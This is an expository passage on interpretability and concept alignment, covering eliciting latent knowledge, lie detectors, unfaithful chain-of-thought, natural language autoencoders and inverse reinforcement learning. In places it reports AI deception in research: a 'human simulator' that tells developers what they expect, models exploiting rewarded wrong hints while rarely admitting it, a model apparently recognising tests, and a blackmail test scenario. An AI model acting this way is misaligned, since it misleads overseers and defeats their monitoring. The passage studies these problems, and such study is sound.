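The function is usually linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if it can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, on a few assumptions:

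- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The result depends chiefly on the second assumption. If every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input exactly. A complicated enough function can then compute what the algorithm would do with that input and put the network into a state that gives the matching output, even if the network itself does not carry out the algorithm.

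Sutter and colleagues tried this on the sentences about Juana and Kristi, using language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A flexible function let them match the algorithm almost perfectly to models that still had random parameters and couldn't do the task. When they used a linear function, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it roughly tracked the model's performance on the task.

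This makes a strong case for linear functions, which also have some independent support. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although some variables need several dimensions. But if researchers mostly look with linear methods, they will mostly find linear representations. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a function to allow.

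Their result is less damaging to careful experiments than it first appears. The theorem establishes that a matching function exists, not that researchers could learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible function, it worked well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from its training data. Researchers therefore have to test interventions on unfamiliar cases, just as they test probes. An intervention shows that a state affects the output on the inputs they tried, but it may work differently on others.

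### Eliciting latent knowledge

These tests rely on people being able to recognise the right answer. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center described what can go wrong when people can't. They called the problem eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers can't observe.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter that receives measurements such as rainfall and temperature and answers its developers' questions about the weather. The developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, which they didn't observe. The system may have worked this out from subtle patterns in the measurements, but the developers can reward only answers that look right to them.

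Training could produce either of two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives their original names, *direct translator* and *human simulator*. A direct translator reports what the system's internal states represent about the sunshine. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence available to people. If the developers reach the right conclusion in every training case, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only when people would be mistaken, which is when developers most need an honest report.

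Mistakes in the training labels make matters worse. If the developers mislabel 3% of the training cases, a human simulator that predicts their judgements perfectly will score 100%, while a perfect translator will score 97%. So training would favour the simulator. Levinstein and Herrmann similarly argue that if some labels are wrong, a truth probe might do better by detecting what people believe than by detecting what is true.

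Developers can sometimes check the system's answers, so the weather example doesn't by itself establish the impossibility in the paper's title. They might obtain satellite images for some days and train the system on what the images show. The translator would do well, but so would a simulator of people who had seen the images. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model to answer for evaluators with various amounts of oversight, then asking it to answer for an ideal evaluator. This may work if the model learns how answers improve as evaluators learn more. But the model might instead treat the ideal evaluator like the best one from training, and the training data can't rule this out.

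Eliciting latent knowledge is a serious problem for the correlation view, because both reporters answer correctly in every case that people can judge. Shared concepts don't solve it either, because a system could have exactly our concept of sunshine, use it to work out that the sun was shining, and still tell its developers what they expect to hear. If the system had no concept close to ours, even a direct translator might have no accurate answer.

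### Whether tests and monitoring can be enough

Someone who thinks reliable correlation is enough can accept all these failures and still deny that shared concepts would fix them. Probes failed on negated sentences because researchers had trained them on affirmative ones, and von Klinski and colleagues recommend training data that separates truth from the properties that usually accompany it. Some correlations also remain reliable under new conditions. Google DeepMind's linear probe for harmful intent, for example, performed well on unfamiliar prompts.

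Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope, which they still find plausible, is that a detector can be useful as one of several tools even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that detectors could support claims like "this model does not believe that it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". Their results show that detectors are far from supporting such claims.

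Combining detectors helps only if they fail on different cases. Suppose two detectors each miss 40% of lies. If their failures are independent, only 16% of lies will get past both. If researchers trained both detectors on the same prompted lies, the detectors may miss the same 40%, in which case the second adds nothing.

People can also monitor a system while they use it. If the bank's staff checked 200 messages a week, they would expect to find about 4 disagreements when D made up 2% of messages and about 80 when it made up 40%. They would notice the change within a week and could retrain the classifier without knowing what category it had learned. Pierucci and colleagues similarly want to study internal states that nobody can interpret.

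Monitoring of this kind works when people can recognise mistakes and recover from a few. The bank can do both, because customers who lose money will complain and the bank can refund them. Monitoring would not help the developers of the weather reporter, who would mark the human simulator's mistakes as correct. It is also a poor safeguard against a model that behaves well until it gets one chance to do something irreversible.

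Wider testing also depends on how well the tester understands the human category. Levinstein and Herrmann tried negated sentences because they knew that a sentence and its negation can't both be true. The machine didn't need to share the concept of truth for this test to work, but the researchers had to know which cases would separate truth from the features that usually accompany it. People understand some categories less well, such as deception by a system more capable than they are, and for those it is harder to know which cases to try.

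## Whether explanations in human words let people predict a model

People who don't know which cases to test could ask for an explanation. If someone at the bank reads that the scam classifier flags messages from strangers that ask for money, she will probably think right away of testing charity appeals. The explanation helps only if she takes its words to mean what they stand for in the classifier. One way to check this is to test whether people predict the model's behavior better after reading the explanation.

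### Measuring what an explanation adds

A model is simulatable when people can predict its output on new inputs. To measure what an explanation contributes, researchers have people make predictions with and without it:

gain = % of outputs predicted correctly with explanations − % predicted correctly without them

Suppose Priya studies 16 of SmartCredit's decisions and then predicts its decisions on 32 new applications. A prediction is right if it matches SmartCredit's decision, even where SmartCredit is wrong about the borrower. She gets 20 right, or 62.5%. She then studies the 16 decisions again, this time with an explanation of each, and predicts the same 32 again. If she gets 24 right, or 75%, the gain is 12.5 percentage points.

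Researchers call this forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict what the model will do when someone changes the input. Lucie, for example, could predict what SmartCredit would decide if her application showed no missed payments. This test is good at exposing reasons that sound plausible but had no effect on the output.

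Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe several ways such a test can make an explanation seem more helpful than it is. The explanation may reveal the model's answer, so people have to be tested on cases that weren't explained to them. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the subject can score 90% just by giving the true answer, so the test should contain as many wrong outputs as right ones. Researchers also need to know how well people predict after seeing the same examples without explanations, and Hase and Bansal found no earlier study that had measured this.

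### What people learn from explanations

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates and collected 2,166 predictions from them. Some students predicted whether a neural network would classify a film review as positive. Others predicted whether a network would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. The study compared four kinds of explanation, and a combination of all four:

- LIME lists the features that matter most for outputs near a given input, with a weight for each.
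- Anchor gives a rule under which the model nearly always produces the same output.
- Prototype shows a similar example and the features that make it similar.
- Decision boundary shows a series of small edits that change the output.

The table gives the gain in percentage points. The last two columns cover the same predictions as the first two, but grouped by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
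|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of these gains, LIME's on income and Prototype's on counterfactual tests, are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped. But the study was too small to rule out useful effects. For the combined explanations on film reviews, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15.

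In one of the failures, the network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the output for an altered sentence that began "A teary film". Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't cover the altered sentence. After reading one of the explanations, 7 of 13 students predicted correctly, about as many as would by guessing. Every student knew what "bittersweet" meant, but this shared vocabulary didn't help them predict the output.

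In a larger study by Colin and colleagues in 2022, 1,150 participants saw heat maps marking the parts of a picture that had influenced an image classifier, then predicted its output on new pictures. The heat maps helped when the classifier relied on a misleading background to tell huskies from wolves, and when it sorted leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. They didn't help people predict a classifier's mistakes on a broad collection of everyday photographs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier study in which highlighting parts of a picture also didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about that picture.

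A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but people have to work out which features in those parts mattered. If the map marks the snow behind a husky, most people will guess "snow". If it marks the edge of a leaf, they have to notice what is special about the edge, and a photograph of a kitchen may contain too many possible features for them to guess the right one.

### Prediction and trust

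People's ratings of an explanation are a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict the model. Hase and Bansal had students rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Higher ratings didn't reliably go with better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. The combined explanations were among the best rated but had no clear effect on accuracy.

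In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, measuring how well they could predict a model separately from how much they trusted it. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. Everyone who had the model saw the same predicted prices, but only some could see its formula. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight.

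Participants who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's prices best. But they followed the model no more closely than other participants did, even though its estimates were better than their own, and they were no better at noticing its mistakes. The model priced the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high. Participants who could see a formula corrected these prices less than those who couldn't.

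Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. When they added a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. In another experiment, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with a formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments.

These results matter for the shared-concept view because the participants knew what a bathroom was and the formula used the word in the ordinary way. They could work out exactly what the model would do with the number of bathrooms. But to catch the mistake, they also had to remember that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, which the formula left out. People who can predict a model don't necessarily compare its output with what they already know.

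### When a model explains itself

The models in these studies needed a separate method to explain them, but language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences. Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether this written reasoning mentions what changed a model's answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

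This is counterfactual simulation with the correct prediction already known, because removing the hint would change the model's answer in every one of these cases. Someone who reads reasoning that doesn't mention the hint has no reason to expect that change, so a reader of Claude's reasoning would be misled about three-quarters of the time. The figure covers only cases in which a hint changed the answer, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of all written reasoning is unfaithful.

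Further training that rewarded Claude for correct answers to hard problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In another experiment, models learned to exploit hints that pointed to wrong but rewarded answers. They did this on over 99% of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

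A hint may be an unusually hard test of written reasoning, since a model can follow one without writing anything down. If a model can't solve a problem without written steps, the steps are more likely to have helped produce the answer. Written reasoning should be a better guide to long calculations than to small influences like a professor's opinion. It may also become a worse guide over time. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

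This can happen even when the model uses words in their ordinary sense. "Professor" can mean exactly the same thing to the model and the reader, and the model's explanation can still leave the professor out, just as people's explanations can leave out what influenced them.

### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's own account by translating its activations instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic used while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It works as follows:

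1. The researchers take the activation h from one layer of the model, at one point in a text.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a few short passages describing it.
3. A second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only this description and produces an estimate, ĥ, of the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

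The score is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture:

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If the reconstruction error averages 3, and guessing the average activation every time would give an error of 10, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being readable or true. In early runs without special preparation, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude write summaries of many text snippets, phrased as guesses about what a model reading them would be thinking. They first trained both copies on these summaries, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

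The descriptions have led people to discoveries they could check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly called the user Russian, even before anything in the text suggested it. The researchers guessed that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data but left the answers untranslated, and they later found data like this. The descriptions had let people predict something they hadn't seen, which is better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation of something they had already seen. But this is one success, and we can't learn from a case study how often the descriptions mislead people.

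Editing a description can also change what the model does. Opus 4.6 usually ended a rhyme about a hungry man and a carrot with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's own made it end the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, though the edit worked cleanly only about half the time. So the descriptions capture something the model uses. It is less certain that the model was planning the rhyme in the way the description suggests, because the edited description contained the word "mouse" many times.

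### A good score with false descriptions

Many of the claims in these descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. For example, the description for a passage on Korean dynastic records might mention a source that the passage never cites. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text.

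A more worrying result comes from an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained two autoencoders that differed only in the summaries used to prepare them. One set was normal, and for the other they told Claude to make every statement false. They then measured how well each autoencoder rebuilt the activations and had Claude check the claims in its descriptions against the text.

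| Prepared with | Score | Plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The reconstructor did almost as well with descriptions that were nearly all wrong. Further training didn't make the normal descriptions more truthful either. The share of their claims that were plausible fell from about 21% before the main stage of training to 7.6% at the end.

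Part of the reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers prepared an autoencoder using only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with that word, it scored 0.67. The errors may also have followed a regular pattern. If the verbaliser always mentions a book when the text is about exercise, the reconstructor can infer exercise from "book", but a human reader would think the text was about books.

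This experiment shows that a high score isn't evidence that the descriptions are true. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 scored lower than either autoencoder here, at 0.61, but its descriptions contained far more plausible claims. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual data, and its normal autoencoder produced much less accurate descriptions than Anthropic's. The result therefore doesn't show that descriptions of Claude are mostly nonsense.

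Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a flaw in the method's central test. A description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, much as "seat 14C" identifies one passenger on a plane without describing her. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, got a result that fits their argument. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

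### Signs that the words carry their usual meaning

Other tests might distinguish a shared concept from a code that works, even if the score can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information doesn't seem to depend on particular words or their order. But these changes preserve the text's ordinary meaning, so they can't detect a code that relies on that meaning. For example, if "book" stands for exercise, the reconstructor may also recover exercise from "livre".

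Another suspicion is that the verbaliser ignores most of the activation and just infers the text that produced it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with versions of the same model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. When three of them were given the same text, the descriptions of their activations gave three different answers. Because the text was identical, the differences must have come from the activations.

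*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on word analogies and found some compositional structure in how it maps activations to language. We would expect this if the model has concepts it can combine, because parts of a description should then correspond to reusable parts of an activation. However, a well-designed code could also have this structure.

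The test closest to simulatability measures whether a reader learns more with the description than without it. Most of Anthropic's own tests can't measure this. They show that descriptions become more informative during training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of them. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) made the comparison. One of its tasks was to name a writer's native language from an essay in English. Qwen3-8B read either the text or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in the text. Across the tasks, it was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question.

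So the descriptions supplied information that the model couldn't or wouldn't report from the text alone. But the reader was Qwen3-8B, and the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model. The two might use words in the same unusual ways, as Gemma and Gemini seemed to with "lack". To rule this out, researchers could repeat Hase and Bansal's experiment with these descriptions, giving one group of people only the text and another the text and the descriptions.

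### Suspicion of being tested

The difference between identifying a state and saying what it means matters most when people use the descriptions to judge a model's safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They described its activations at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. They also flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, but those conversations really were about designing tests.

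The measure also fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and rose when they added a direction associated with being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and normal use, but object that it need not be a belief about being tested, because a state that represented artificial-sounding prompts would respond to the same changes. The two interpretations lead to different predictions if a real customer writes an oddly formal request, since a model that tracked artificiality might then behave as it does in tests. A very realistic test that the model recognised for some other reason would also help distinguish between them.

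People may also read too much into what a description leaves out. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own written output, apparently because the 50 points described covered only a small part of a long response. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who believes the method reveals a model's true thoughts would treat such an omission as proof of innocence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for a general audience, encourages that belief by saying that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

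### States that are ready to become words

A second method from 2026 avoids having a model write descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. They take the activation h in some layer and measure how small changes to it would affect the activation in the last layer, h_last, at that point and later in the text. Averaging over a thousand prompts gives

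J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h

Leaving aside a rescaling step, the score for a word w is then

score(w) = u_w · (J h)

where u_w holds the weights that the model itself uses to turn its last activation into a score for that word. The highest-scoring words show what the model is disposed to talk about, even if it doesn't do so in this text. Averaging over many prompts matters because it removes effects that depend on one particular context.

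Each word has its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that combine a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, yet it has a large influence on Claude Sonnet 4.5's reports about its own states. The researchers prompted the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced the chosen item with another by changing its representation either inside the J-space or outside it. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time when they changed the part inside the J-space, and 5% of the time when they changed the part outside it.

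These states were chosen for their effect on the words the model says, so it is more interesting that they can also affect answers that don't include those words. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" became active inside the model, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

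In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same change produced "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". This is much better evidence of a shared concept than a high reconstruction score, because a code that merely identified the activation would not be expected to produce all four answers. A person's concept of China is useful because she can combine it with whatever else she is thinking about, and here one state supported four of the inferences a person would draw.

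One limit of this evidence is that the basic method labels each state with a single word or word fragment from the model's vocabulary, so it finds only states that already have such a name. Pierucci and colleagues describe the J-space as a specific part of a model's activity. The remaining 90% of the variation may contain distinctions for which no word exists, but most of it could equally be routine information such as grammar, because a share of variation doesn't show how many concepts it contains.

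Second, a model can use information that never enters the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to supply the next word of a passage, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" appeared among the words the method found only when they asked what part of speech the next word would be. After they removed the most active contents of the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

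This affects what people can predict. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Someone who could read only the J-space would have predicted the first two results correctly but wrongly expected Claude to continue in French.

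## Whether a machine must share a concept to follow instructions that use it

A machine can also misunderstand what a person's instruction covers. Cappelen and Dever take an example from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, the rule that no AI system may injure a human being or, by inaction, allow one to come to harm. They say we can't tell a system to follow this rule if it has no concept of injury or harm.

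They don't think we would have to give up on the rule, because the system might have its own concept that is suitably related to harm. To find out, we could check whether facts about human flourishing help determine what that concept refers to. We could also consider what role the distinction between flourishing and non-flourishing lives plays for us.

A concept could pass this check and still cover the wrong cases. Suppose a hospital's system has the category "tissue damage", which depends on facts about people's health. The category includes surgery, which usually helps people, and leaves out humiliation. With this category, the rule would stop the system from performing surgery but not from humiliating a patient.

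If a machine's category of harm includes everything that people call harm and more, a machine that never causes anything in the category will never harm anyone. But the second half of the rule requires the machine to prevent harm, and a wider category makes it more intrusive when it does so. If the category includes every bruise, for example, the machine will stop children from playing football.

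Current language models have learned from a lot of writing about injuries, so they are unlikely to lack the concept altogether. A more likely problem is that their concept matches ours in familiar cases but differs in unusual ones.

### Concepts before values

Rane, Bruna and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values. One of their examples is a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may agree that everyone should get an equal share and still disagree about whether the shares are equal.

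The example shows that a shared value isn't enough, but it doesn't show that shared concepts have to come first. If the adult pours the juice into two identical glasses, the child will agree that the shares are equal without having learned anything about volume. Their judgments then correlate reliably, but only while the glasses are identical.

Rane and colleagues also mention an image classifier that had learned to label images with snowy backgrounds "wolf", and a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. They attribute these failures to the machines' concepts, but a defender of the correlation view would say the systems were tested on too narrow a range of cases.

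Rane and colleagues set a fairly modest standard. They accept that two people can talk about apples even if one imagines a red apple and the other a green one. They want conversation with an AI to work as well as conversation between people, a goal that a defender of correlation could also accept.

### Inferring what a person wants

A more precise version of the argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring people's goals from what they do. An observer asks which rewards, R, would best explain a person's actions:

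P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

This usually assumes that the person sees the situation as it really is. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, drop that assumption. Their observer also infers the person's construal, T, a possibly simplified picture of the situation:

P(R, T | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, T) × P(R, T)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

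We can illustrate how the two observers reason with invented numbers. Suppose Alice makes three trips in different parts of the city. On the first, the bakery and the fast-food place are both on the street, and she chooses the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard, and she chooses fast food. If both places seem open to her, she picks her favourite 90% of the time, and if only one does, she always goes there.

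| Alice prefers | Knows the buildings are unlocked | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard observer considers only the rows marked "Yes". If both preferences seemed equally likely beforehand, this observer is 90% sure that Alice prefers fast food (0.081 / 0.09). An observer who starts by treating all four rows as equally likely is 83% sure that she prefers the bakery (0.909 / 1.09).

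Rane and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated people walking through simple maps with shortcuts. The two observers did about equally well when the walkers knew about the shortcuts, but when, like Alice, they didn't, the standard observer was confident in a wrong conclusion.

They also give an upper limit on how much reward a machine could lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ [γ / (1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest error in the person's picture)

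Here γ is the weight a planner gives to each step compared with the step before. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the first factor rises from 90 to 9,900, so a misunderstanding can cause a far greater loss in tasks that require planning a long way ahead. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the usual loss may be smaller.

To test whether people reason about construals, Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants the routes of four imaginary walkers. Participants said whether each walker knew about the shortcuts and which of two goals the walker preferred. At least 98% identified the preferred goal in three cases, and 70% did in the fourth, which resembled Alice's. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the observer that considered construals and at 0.76 with those of the standard observer, but each correlation is based on only four data points. Because the instructions told participants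 that walkers might not be paying attention to the shortcuts, the experiment shows that people can take this possibility into account, but not that they would think of it themselves.

Alice's problem may not involve concepts at all. She knows what an unlocked building is but is wrong about which buildings are unlocked. The observer that understands her best has a different picture of the city, one that includes both the open doors and the fact that she has missed them. A machine therefore has to be able to represent how a person sees things, but it doesn't have to see them the same way. It still needs to share some concepts with her, because an observer that couldn't tell places people can enter from places they can't would never consider that Alice had confused them.

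The researchers also told their model in advance which feature people might overlook. They acknowledge that real situations contain countless such features.

Even the improved observer describes what Alice wants as a reward for each place. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that a single scale of this kind leaves out how our values depend on one another. Two people might enjoy swimming equally, one for her health and the other for the company. If the pool closes, a helpful machine might suggest a bicycle to the first and a book club to the second, but it couldn't tell from their equal scores for swimming which to suggest to whom.

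### Learning a category from a few examples

People who can't define a word can often give examples of what it refers to. How many examples a machine needs may depend on whether its measure of similarity matches people's. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. They then gave each model between 1 and 80 labelled pictures per category and tested how well it recognised other pictures from those categories.

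The models most similar to people learned best, but the least similar models did better than those in the middle, so performance plotted against similarity was roughly U-shaped. The models' accuracy on unusual pictures of familiar objects followed the same pattern. The table gives averages for groups of five models, using one of the study's three measures of similarity.

| Similarity to people | Sketches | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Photographs that fool most models |
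|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 48% | 62% | 60% |
| Average | 27% | 39% | 10% |
| Lowest | 38% | 51% | 31% |

Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted the U shape from a theory of communication. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions like "Is it more like a cat or a car?" In the student's own representation, each answer has a probability ε of being the wrong way round. The useful information in each answer is

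C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. If ε is 0, every answer is fully informative. If ε is 0.1, the student needs nearly twice as many answers, and if it is 0.5, no number is enough. But if ε is 1, every answer is fully informative again, because a student who knows that all the answers are reversed can simply turn them round.

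This is less encouraging for systems that are very unlike us than it looks on the graph. A student at the far end of the U has our similarities exactly reversed, so its representation is still closely related to ours. A system whose similarities had nothing to do with ours would be at 0.5, where performance is worst. The theory can explain the success of the least humanlike models only if they disagreed with people on more than half of the comparisons. That would be surprising, because they had all trained on pictures that people had labelled.

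The design of the models may explain part of the result. Every model in the BEiT family had very low similarity to people but learned well from few examples. The U-shaped relation accounted for only about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example per category. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity to people is often sufficient for learning from little data but not necessary.

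Comparing existing models can't show that similarity caused the better learning. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) gives better evidence because its researchers changed the similarity. They trained image models further, using people's odd-one-out choices, and report that this helped the models learn from few examples.

### Learning what people value

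*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether representing actions as people do also helps a machine learn which ones people approve of. The machine repeatedly chose one of ten actions, drawn at random from a set of 50, and received a score based on human moral judgements. To guess the scores of actions it hadn't tried, it had to rely on a fixed table of how similar the actions were.

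A simplified example shows why the table matters. Suppose a robot has learned that stealing sweets scores 20 out of 100 and sharing lunch scores 90, and is now deciding whether to keep a lost wallet. If it judges keeping the wallet to be much more like stealing, and gives stealing a weight of 0.8 and sharing 0.2, it will expect a score of 34 and leave the wallet alone. A robot that compares actions by the movements involved might use weights of 0.3 and 0.7, expect a score of 69 and keep the wallet.

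Wynn and colleagues report that machines with more humanlike tables learned faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning. The result held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. In their theory, errors grow steadily as similarity to people falls, even when similarity is at its lowest. This differs from the U shape because this student uses its own table as it stands and can't detect that its answers are reversed. Wynn and colleagues consider similarity helpful but not sufficient for learning values.

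Systems that follow instructions may learn some of this structure in training. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) found that models trained to follow verbal commands organise meanings partly as language models do. However, it compared models with one another, so it doesn't show that they organise meanings as people do.

### Repair in conversation

Someone who thinks correlation is enough can say that people don't need any of this to get useful work from a machine. An instruction succeeds if the machine does what the person intended in the cases that come up, however much the two would differ on other cases, and the person can correct the machine's mistakes.

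A short correction can do much to align a listener's concept with the speaker's. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes aligning concepts as passing on a small "seed" that grows into the intended concept in a shared world. For example, an English speaker can often learn the Chinese word for "horse" from one line in a dictionary. But if the listener groups things differently, as the robot with the wallet did, the same seed may grow into a different concept.

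*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes a way to organise such corrections. In its main example, someone asks an AI to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The AI adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bolder shapes and less text. Asking the AI to "make it less childish" might fix the cartoons but spoil something else. The paper suggests that the AI instead show the person its interpretation as an editable list of features, preferred values, constraints and priorities.

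The person can correct the AI in three ways:

- add information about the situation, such as that children will see the poster from across a hallway
- suggest another way of thinking about the task, such as treating the poster as a museum display
- change the interpretation directly, for example by putting readability ahead of novelty

Each response gives the two sides new evidence about where they differ, which guides them better than message tags that record only whether they agree. The exchange ends when the remaining differences no longer matter for the task, which Subramonyam and colleagues call task-sufficient alignment, or when the person gives up. A small difference about a safety requirement may matter more than a large difference in what two collaborators associate with a word.

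Nobody has yet tested whether the proposal works. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it through more than 200 hours of discussion, then applied it to problems that users reported with three existing systems. One system wrote quiz questions that missed what was important in a textbook passage. They suggest it may have focused on names that appeared often, while teachers cared about causes. They say this is only one plausible interpretation. They also say experiments should compare their method with ordinary prompting.

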